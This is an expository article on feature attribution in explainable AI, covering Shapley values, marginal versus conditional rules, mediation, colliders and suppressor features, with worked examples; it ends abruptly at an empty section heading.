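# Explaining a model's behaviour from observational data when features mediate or cancel each other

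## What it means to explain a model from recorded data

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a set of measurements and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a score for a piece of writing. Training adjusts the function on past examples until its output is close to some real-world quantity, called the target. People who rely on a model often want to know why it gave a particular output, and explainable AI is the field that tries to tell them. Its most common product is the feature attribution, which gives each feature (a measured property of the input, such as age or word count) a score intended to show how much that feature contributed to the output.

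Analysts usually work from observational data, meaning records of inputs and outputs collected without deliberately changing anything. Some can also run the model on inputs they choose. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who cannot, and who have only a table of inputs and the model's predictions. The features in observational data tend to vary together. For example, older patients have higher blood pressure, and longer texts contain more of nearly every word. This causes much of the difficulty in interpreting an attribution, because a feature can look important or unimportant due to another feature that varies with it.

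### Three meanings of "does this feature matter?"

The question can mean at least three things:

- Does the model's formula use the feature?
- Would changing the feature in the world change the model's output?
- Is the feature associated with the target?

Whether the formula uses a feature is a fact about a mathematical function, so an analyst who can run the model can determine it by changing that input, holding the others fixed and observing the output. This requires no theory of where the inputs came from. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's true properties from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and point out that the entered numbers cause the output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

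Changing a feature in the world is different because other features may change in response. When a patient ages ten years, their blood pressure will probably rise too, and the model uses both as inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanation methods, even some that rely heavily on causal intuition, for ignoring this. Finally, a feature is associated with the target if the target tends to differ between records with high and low values of that feature. This association requires neither a model nor a causal relationship.

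In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) take a similar list from earlier statistical work: a variable's impact on the function taken at face value, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and the change in the real outcome if somebody intervened on it. The last of these is their causal notion. It concerns the real outcome, while the second question above concerns the model's output, and the two can move in opposite directions.

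In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a standard tree-based model on eight features to predict who would renew. They computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used software package, and found that the model predicted higher renewal for customers who reported more bugs. Yet they had built the simulation so that reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal slightly less likely. The pattern came from how much each customer needed the product, which was not among the model's features. Customers who needed the product more used it more and so reported more bugs, but they were also more likely to renew.

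The formula uses bug reports, which are associated with renewal. If the company acted on this by shipping more bugs, bug reports and predicted renewals would rise, but actual renewals would fall. The model also associated larger discounts with fewer renewals, because sales staff offered them to lukewarm customers, although in the simulation discounts slightly increased renewals. The model may still forecast well, but its attributions are a poor guide to what the company should do.

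A feature can also predict the output perfectly without appearing in the model's formula. Janzing and colleagues use the model f(x1, x2) = x1 on data where the two features are always equal, so the output always equals X2.

### Observing and intervening

The observational expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the records in which X happened to equal x. The interventional expectation E[Y | do(X = x)] is instead the average that Y would have if somebody set X to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes.

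Zhao and Hastie illustrate the gap with a student whose grade depends on hours of study: Grade = α + β·Hours + noise. An extra hour of study raises the grade by β on average. A teacher can also run the regression backwards to estimate from a grade how long the student studied, and the estimate may be good. But handing out a few bonus points raises the grade without changing the hours the student has already studied.

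The difference has a simple form when two features X1 and X2 share a hidden common cause, neither acts on the other, and both affect Y. Simplified to that case, the formulas in Janzing and colleagues are:

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = Σ E[Y | x1, x2] · P(x2)

E[Y | X1 = x1] = Σ E[Y | x1, x2] · P(x2 | x1)

Both sums run over the possible values of X2 and differ only in their weights. Setting X1 from outside leaves the distribution of X2 unchanged, so the weights are P(x2). Observing X1 gives information about X2, so the weights become P(x2 | x1), and part of the apparent influence of X1 then comes from X2.

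The word "intervene" can also mislead, because people use it both for acting on the world and for changing a number in the model's input. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model intervention effect" for the change in the prediction when one feature is switched from 0 to 1 and every other input stays the same. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales has a sizeable effect of this kind, even though banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

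Cheng and colleagues prove that a feature's average model intervention effect is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided four conditions hold. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The data must also be faithful, meaning that every independence in them reflects a missing causal link and never a cancellation. These are strong conditions, and the ice cream model fails the second if its table has no column for the weather.

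### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Following the arrows never leads back to the same point. Intervening on a variable means deleting every arrow that points into it. Any route through the graph is built from three patterns.

In a chain, A → M → B, A affects B through M, which is called a mediator. For example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and patients with headaches take aspirin. Taking the drug is therefore associated with taking aspirin, but among patients with equally bad headaches, knowing who took the drug doesn't help predict who took aspirin.

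In a fork, A ← C → B, one variable, called a confounder, affects two others. *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* gives the old example that regions with more storks have more births, where economic development is commonly suspected of causing both. The association disappears among regions at the same level of development.

Chains and forks thus produce the same pattern in a table of data, an association that vanishes once the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states that mediation and confounding are statistically identical in the standard statistical models, and that only conceptual grounds can separate them.

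The collider, A → C ← B, behaves the other way round. Its two causes may be unrelated at the start and become associated once somebody knows the value of their common effect. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's orders. Blood glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. What a person ate this morning has no bearing on whether they have diabetes. Now suppose the reading is 129. Leaving the noise aside, a diabetic who ate 10 units of carbohydrate fits that reading, and so does a healthy patient who ate 110. Given the reading, a big breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes, and Martin and Haufe find that ordinary attributions do give carbohydrates a negative score. A careless reader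 would conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

A collider can distort an analysis even when nobody includes it deliberately. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that childhood circumstances and school grades both influence how far a person has got in education by age 25. A dataset that contains only graduates therefore distorts the relation between childhood circumstances and grades.

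### Direct, indirect and total effects

When a mediator is present, "the effect of X on Y" is ambiguous. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses the classic example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill's direct effect, with pregnancy held fixed, is to raise the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The total effect is what an experiment would find if it assigned the pill at random and controlled nothing else. It can be positive or negative, depending on how likely the women were to become pregnant.

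Let x* be a reference value of X (no pill) and x the new value (pill). Write Y(x, z) for the value that Y would take if someone set X to x and the mediator to z, and Z(x) for the value that the mediator takes by itself under x. Averaged over the population, Pearl's definitions come to:

- Total effect: Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Natural direct effect: Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Natural indirect effect: Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

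The direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without that change. The indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays fixed but the mediator takes the value it would have had if X had changed. Pearl distinguishes both from a controlled direct effect, Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), in which the analyst sets the mediator to the same level z for everyone.

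In a linear system, the direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow from X to Y, the indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along the path through the mediator, and the total effect is their sum. In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects can add up to something very different from the total. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the treatment cures the patient, because it leads them to take aspirin, which makes the drug work. For the same reason, the controlled direct effect is not zero when the patient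 is made to take aspirin.

Whether the direct or the total effect matters depends on the purpose. Pearl observes that a lawsuit over hiring discrimination concerns the direct effect of an applicant's sex, not the effect through qualifications. A health authority deciding on a drug for a whole population, given existing aspirin use, wants to know the total effect.

### The Shapley value

Most feature attributions in current use derive from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Suppose Ann and Bob run a market stall. Ann would earn 10 alone, Bob would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. Ann adds 10 if she arrives first and 50 − 20 = 30 if she arrives second. Her Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 20. By the same reasoning, Bob's is 30, and the two shares add up to 50.

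For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is what the model would output on average if it had only the features in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the average output if it also had feature i. The right-hand bracket is therefore how much the average output changes when feature i is added to S. The left-hand bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. The scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

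One drawback is the amount of computation required. The number of feature sets doubles with each feature, so twenty features already give about a million, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists exact computation as NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases. Defining v is the deeper difficulty. A model with two inputs cannot run on one, so somebody has to decide what to use in place of the missing input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should reflect the model's formula or the relations in the data. When features are correlated, the options can give quite different scores for the same model and input.

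### A feature with a coefficient and no correlation

A model with two features is enough to pull the meanings of "matter" apart. Let X1 have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X2 = 0.5·X1 + e,

where e is independent of X1 and has mean 0 and variance 0.75. X2 then has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and its correlation with X1 is 0.5. The model is

f = 2·X2 − X1.

Substituting the expression for X2 gives f = 2·(0.5·X1 + e) − X1 = X1 + 2e − X1 = 2e, so X1 cancels out. For a record with X1 = 2 and e = 0.5, X2 is 1.5 and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. With X1 = −2 and the same e, X2 is −0.5 and the output is again −1 + 2 = 1. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between X1 and the output is exactly zero, while the correlation between X2 and the output is about 0.87.

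Yet X1 has a coefficient of −1, so raising it by one unit while holding X2 fixed lowers the output by one. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical example, in which the best possible model gives full weight to a feature that is independent of the model's output. They take this as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

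Suppose the model is perfect, so the target Y equals 2e in every record. To see what role X1 plays in the formula, let X1 be age, X2 blood pressure and Y the severity of some disease, all in standardised units.

One possibility is that age has nothing to do with the disease, but both raise blood pressure, so that X2 = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·Y. This makes blood pressure a collider. To predict the disease from blood pressure, the model has to subtract the part due to age, and the coefficient of −1 on age does this. Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor, because the model uses it only to remove noise from another feature.

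The other possibility is that blood pressure causes the disease. Each unit of age raises blood pressure by half a unit, and each unit of blood pressure adds two units of severity, so the indirect effect of age is 0.5 × 2 = +1. Age also has a direct protective effect of −1, say because younger bodies react more strongly to the disease. Blood pressure is now a mediator, and the direct and indirect effects of age cancel, so its total effect is zero.

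In the records these two worlds are identical. Each has the same X1, the same X2 and the same Y, with the same joint distribution down to the last decimal, so every statistic comes out the same in both. So does every attribution score that an analyst computes from the model and the records alone. Only interventions separate them:

| Change in the world | Model's output | Disease, if age is only noise | Disease, if age has opposing effects |
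|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 by 1 and let X2 respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise X1 by 1 and hold X2 fixed | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Raise X2 by 1 and hold X1 fixed | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The bottom row matters in practice. A pill that lowers blood pressure will help the patient if blood pressure causes the disease, but if it is only a symptom, the pill will make the model's prediction more favourable and leave the patient as ill as before.

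The theorem of Cheng and colleagues shows where inferring causes from the formula goes wrong here. In the world where age is noise, the feature blood pressure is a consequence of the outcome, which their conditions forbid, and age has a non-zero model intervention effect even though it causes only blood pressure. In the world with opposing effects, the coefficient does reflect a real direct cause, but the data violate faithfulness. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will take the zero correlation to mean that there is no causal link, and conclude that age is noise. That conclusion may well be the more likely one, since exact cancellation takes a coincidence, but it rests on an assumption about the world that doesn't come from the records.

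We cannot even determine from the table alone whether changing X1 would change the output. In both stories, age affects blood pressure, so the output stays the same when X1 changes. If a hidden common cause produced the correlation of 0.5 instead, X2 would not respond to a change in X1, and the output would fall by one.

The same ambiguity arises when the numbers are not chosen to cancel. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) fit a mediation model to three mutually correlated variables, X, M and Y. In this model, X has a direct effect of 0.70 on Y and an indirect effect of 0.04 through M. They then reverse only the arrow between M and Y. The new model fits the data exactly as well, but now X has a direct effect of −0.55 on M and an indirect effect of 0.65 on M through Y. They count six causal graphs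 that fit any three such variables equally well, or 109 if hidden common causes are possible.

More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the competing graphs, because the graphs all predict the same records. In the example with age and blood pressure, an experiment on X1 alone would not help either if X2 were free to respond, because the top row of the table is all zeros. Somebody would have to change blood pressure and see what happens to the disease, or already know which of the two comes first.

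## How attribution methods remove a feature from a model

An attribution method scores a feature by comparing the model's outputs with and without it. Setting a standardised feature to zero does not remove it, because zero is the feature's average value. The method therefore needs a rule for what replaces the missing value. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this rule is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution.

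### The marginal and conditional rules

Let x be the record to explain, S the set of features whose values the method keeps, and x_S those values. The marginal rule draws the remaining features from their overall distribution, whatever the kept values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional rule draws them from their distribution among records that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

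If a patient is 80 and the method removes blood pressure, the marginal rule averages the output over the blood pressures of patients of all ages. The conditional rule averages only over the blood pressures of 80-year-olds. When the features are independent, the two rules give the same result. Researchers also call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".

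In the earlier model f = 2·X2 − X1, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. We also assume that they are jointly normal, so the expected value of one feature is half the known value of the other. The model's output at x = (1, 1) is 1, and its average output is 0.

| Features kept | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | −1 + 2·0 = −1 | −1 + 2·0.5 = 0 |
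| X2 | 2·1 − 0 = 2 | 2·1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

- Marginal: φ(1) = ½·[(−1 − 0) + (1 − 2)] = −1 and φ(2) = ½·[(2 − 0) + (1 − (−1))] = 2
- Conditional: φ(1) = ½·[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1.5)] = −0.25 and φ(2) = ½·[(1.5 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1.25

Both pairs add up to 1, as they must. The marginal scores are easy to interpret because, in a linear model, each is the feature's coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives this formula for independent features, and Chen and colleagues note that under the marginal rule it also holds for correlated ones.

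Each feature's conditional score depends on the values of both features. For this model, the conditional score of X1 is 0.25·x2 − 0.5·x1. A patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 is exactly average in age, and the marginal score of age is 0. The conditional score is +0.25, because somebody who knew only the patient's blood pressure would expect an age of 0.5, and learning that the patient is younger raises the expected output from 1.5 to 2.

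### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Now let the model be f = βX2, which leaves X1 out altogether, and let E[X2 | x1] = αx1 with both means at zero. Under the conditional rule, X1 alone is worth αβx1, because it helps to predict X2. Once X2 is known, X1 adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ(1) = ½·(αβx1 + 0) = αβx1/2

With α = 0.5, β = 2 and x1 = 1, X1 receives an attribution of 0.5 even though the model does not use it, whereas under the marginal rule it receives 0.

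Janzing and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal and the model uses only the first. The conditional rule gives both features the same score. They consider this a serious flaw because a non-zero score then no longer implies that the model depends on the feature. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then also calculated the importance of body mass index, which the model did not use. The marginal rule gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional rule gave it some importance and lowered the scores of the four features in the model.

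Whether that is a flaw depends on what the analyst wants to know. If X1 causes X2 in the world, raising X1 by one unit raises the output by αβ, and the marginal score of zero misses this indirect influence. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) works through a linear model of this kind, in which each marginal value contains only the feature's own term. *RelShap* (2026) treats the transfer of credit as an improvement. When one feature determines another, accounting for the dependence moves half of the derived feature's credit to the feature that determines it.

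The conditional rule does not measure indirect influence correctly either. If X1 causes X2, the score αβx1/2 is only half of what X1 contributes through X2. The score would be the same if X2 caused X1 or if a hidden common cause produced the correlation, even though changing X1 would then not change the output. Causal Shapley values, a third rule, use a causal graph to distinguish these cases.

### Inputs that never occur

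The marginal rule combines values from different records, so it can pair a toddler's height with an adult's weight. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. They keep some pixels of one image and fill in the rest from others, which produces images that no longer look like digits. A model may not behave sensibly on such inputs because it wasn't trained to, yet its outputs on them are used to calculate the score.

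Another test with a known answer used 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features lay near 0 or all lay near 1. The remaining 1% were outliers, in which the first five features lay near the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every record correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. The marginal rule failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule had a far lower error rate. Filling in a record near 0 with values from a record near 1 creates a new outlier, so many of the outlier detections that the marginal rule averaged came from records it had created.

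Two models can also agree on all real data and still receive different marginal scores. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the records. Its marginal score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores of the two models were similar. Frye and colleagues see this as a way to hide discrimination from an auditor.

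The example can also support the use of marginal scores. The second network had largely stopped responding to the entry for sex, and the marginal score reflected that. Other features still carried information about sex, but a conditional score cannot show whether a model uses those features as a stand-in for sex or for other reasons. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would still want to know that the information is there, and the marginal score does not show it.

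*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which two features are always equal in the data and the model belongs to a simple class of functions on a grid. Marginal SHAP scores are then "fully uninformative" about how the model behaves on the data, because changing the function at points where the two features differ can produce any scores. For the same class of functions, the scores are informative when the data are not confined to a line.

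### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the two rules goes back to an approximation in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) by the conditional rule, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate. For Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, they therefore assumed that the features were independent and computed the marginal version.

Aas and colleagues keep the conditional expectation as the definition but reject the shortcut of assuming that features are independent. For somebody who knows only the features in S, the conditional expectation is the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error. Features in real data are rarely independent, so they argue that the shortcut can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and released the software package shapr.

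Janzing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the shortcut was right and the definition wrong. They apply their distinction between an object's real features and the numbers entered into the algorithm: typing a different age into the computer does not alter the entry for blood pressure. An intervention on the inputs in S therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, which gives

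E[ f | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. According to this argument, trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional distributions makes it worse. The argument doesn't rely on causal knowledge about the world, so it supports no conclusion about what would happen if a real patient grew older.

Both groups ran simulations, but these cannot settle whether marginal or conditional scores are better, because each group measured errors against its own definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues used each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, and found that marginal scores were closer. Aas and colleagues used the conditional Shapley values, and found that conditional estimates were closer.

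Conditional scores indicate which features carry information about the outcome. Frye and colleagues showed that if a model predicts the true probabilities perfectly, the conditional v(S) equals the probability of the real outcome given the features in S, whatever the model's formula. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those models. These values agreed with the conditional scores of the original model.

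Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They give one example where an explanation should be true to the model and one where it should be true to the data.

The first is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, replaced the top features with their average values one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, since in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that such a replacement produces. The test also doesn't show what would happen to a real applicant, who may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

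The second example used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. This test is fairer because the correct answer did not come from either rule. But with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, marginal scores did about as well as conditional scores had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

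Current software mostly follows the marginal rule. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for tree-based models. The conditional rule requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of kept features. Rules cruder than the marginal one may be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature independently of all the others, which creates more impossible inputs than the marginal rule does.

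The marginal rule also requires running the model on new inputs. *ExplainerPFN* points out that when this isn't possible, only explanations true to the data are available.

### Three models of a time series

Successive readings of the same quantity are usually correlated, so time series are a difficult case for both rules. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives three small counterexamples. In each, a model forecasts the next value from two readings, X1 followed by X2. In the first two cases X2 = δX1 + noise, and in the third X2 = δX1 exactly.

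- f1 = βX2, which does not use X1
- f2 = βX2 + γX1, which does
- f3 = βX2 + γ(X2 − δX1), in which the bracket is zero on all real data, so that f3 always equals f1 there

By the paper's criterion, X1 should score zero unless it still carries information about the forecast once X2 is known. X1 should therefore score zero for f1 and f3 but not for f2. The table gives X1's scores under four methods. ShapTime adapts Shapley values to time series. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. FIT replaces a reading with a plausible value drawn from a learned conditional distribution.

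| Model | Correct score | Kernel SHAP | ShapTime | Integrated Gradients | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f2 | not 0 | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| f3 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

None of the four methods handles all three models correctly. Kernel SHAP fails on f3 because it evaluates the model on pairs of readings that violate X2 = δX1, where the bracketed term is no longer zero. Its score for X1 is proportional to γδ, and since γ has no effect on real forecasts, the score can be arbitrarily large. FIT avoids impossible inputs but misses the direct influence in f2.

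Despite its title, the paper's theoretical argument analyses a score based on E[f | X1], which is the conditional rule applied to a single feature. That score is proportional to |βδ| for f1 and to |βδ + γ| for f2. When γ = −2βδ the two are equal, so one cannot tell from the score whether the model uses X1 directly. The paper extends this criticism to both marginal and conditional SHAP. It is wrong about marginal SHAP, as the 0.00 for f1 in the table confirms.

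Its treatment of f3 is also open to challenge. When X2 = δX1 exactly, each reading determines the other, so X2 adds no information once X1 is known. By the same criterion, X2 should also score zero, and no feature would then explain why the forecast varies. Conditional Shapley values treat f1 and f3 alike and split the credit equally between the two readings.

### When opposite behaviour gets the same score

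Suppose an analyst cares only about the model and settles on the marginal rule. A natural next step is to use the scores to judge whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the output for this record minus the average output.
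- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, so the theorem does not apply to them. For example, in the model f = βX2, the function belonging to X1 is zero, but its conditional Shapley value is αβx1/2.

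It also assumes that some of the data lie outside the small neighbourhood of the record the question is about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a different, piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that uses a single feature. By the two properties, the feature's score is then f(x) minus the average of f. Let the record have x = 0 and f(0) = 0. Suppose half of the data lie close by, spread evenly on both sides of 0, and half lie further away. Near 0, one model rises, with f(x) = x, and another falls, with f(x) = −x. The nearby outputs average 0 in both. If the distant outputs average −6 in both, the overall average is −3 and the feature's score is 0 − (−3) = 3 in both. Changing the distant outputs can produce any other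 score without changing either model's behaviour near the record.

Therefore, no procedure that uses only the scores can reliably distinguish rising models from falling ones. Its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

Guaranteed rates describe the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore analysed a simple family of curves, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and showed that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to a feature at all. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the record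 sometimes did much better on the tables, but were also close to chance on images.

Part of the experimental result comes from reading a high positive score as a sign that increasing the feature increases the output. But a marginal score depends on the feature's distance from its average as well as on the slope. In the linear model f = 2·X2 − X1, a record with x1 = −1 gives X1 a score of +1, although raising X1 lowers the output. The scores, read this way, would do no better than chance even on many linear models, where dividing by the distance from the average recovers the slope exactly. This reading is common in practice, so the warning to users still applies. The theorem does not depend on this reading, because it covers every way of reading the score.

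The authors' alternative is to ask the model directly: vary the feature, run the model again and look at the output. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ of the record will detect a change of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs.

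Assumptions about the model can also make the scores useful again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values are informative where they are stable, meaning they barely change between neighbouring records. A reader cannot tell from a single value whether it is stable. In one of the paper's examples, people of nearly the same age had age scores with opposite signs.

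### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Many users want only a ranking of the features by overall importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously agree with the scores of the model it describes, stay the same when somebody retrains the model, and order every pair of features. They call a ranking that orders every pair "complete", a sense unrelated to completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

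The theorem assumes that for any two correlated features j and k, one possible trained model scores j higher and another scores k higher. In the proof, a ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the model that scores k higher, so it contradicts that model's scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

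The proof is short, so the result depends mostly on its assumption, and there is good reason to expect that assumption to hold. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The models X1 + X2 and 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 then differ in output by 0.5·(X1 − X2), which has variance 0.5·(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.99, the typical difference is about 0.07, while the outputs have a standard deviation of about 2. Training therefore does little to favour one model over the other, and incidental factors such as the random seed can determine which feature gets more weight.

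Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They describe a lender that must tell applicants the main reason for their rejection. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, the stated reason may depend on the random seed.

Switching to the conditional rule does not help when the two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph, because each model still has an equally good counterpart with the two scores swapped. When the effects differ enough, the ranking becomes stable under either rule. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because two of the paper's tables give reversal rates of 48% and 0% for the same correlation (0.9) and difference in effects (0.2). The experiments on this point also used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which the paper acknowledges is not a true implementation of the conditional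 rule.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average the scores, which they say brings reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features then get equal scores. The average describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on, but the model a lender uses may rely on something else.

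## Suppressor features that help a model without predicting the target

A suppressor carries no information about the target on its own, and yet the best model gives it a weight. In the earlier model f = 2·X2 − X1, age (X1) is a suppressor if blood pressure (X2) reflects both age and the disease (Y):

X2 = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·Y

The best prediction of the disease from blood pressure alone is 1.5·X2, which explains 75% of the variance in Y. Age alone explains none of the variance, but adding it to blood pressure explains the remaining 25%, so training on enough data will give age a weight close to −1.

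### From regression weights to patterns

Paul Horst and colleagues discussed suppressors in 1941, in a survey of methods for predicting success at school, at work and in marriage. Under Anthony Conger's revised definition of 1974, a feature is a suppressor if adding it to a regression increases the predictive value of another feature, as judged by that feature's weight. Age meets this definition because adding it raises the weight of blood pressure from 1.5 to 2.

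Martin and Haufe note that the definitions in this literature partly contradict each other and that some make sense only for linear models. They use a causal definition, in which a suppressor is a feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Here the path is age → blood pressure ← disease. Under this definition, a suppressor may also carry information about the target through another path.

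Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *NeuroImage* in 2014 why suppressors matter to researchers who read a linear model's weights as a map of the brain. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a typical case. A model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region, but it predicts best when it also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region. Anyone who reads the weights as a map will mark both regions as involved in the disease.

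The 2014 paper also proposed a remedy, now known as Pattern. A linear model computes its output from the features. Pattern works in the opposite direction and measures how much each feature varies with the output:

a(j) = Cov(Xj, f) / Var(f)

In the running example, the variance of f is 3. This gives a(1) = (2·0.5 − 1)/3 = 0 for age and a(2) = (2·1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for blood pressure. These are the amounts by which a unit of disease changes each measurement. Brain researchers have adopted the method. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

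### Tests with a known suppressor

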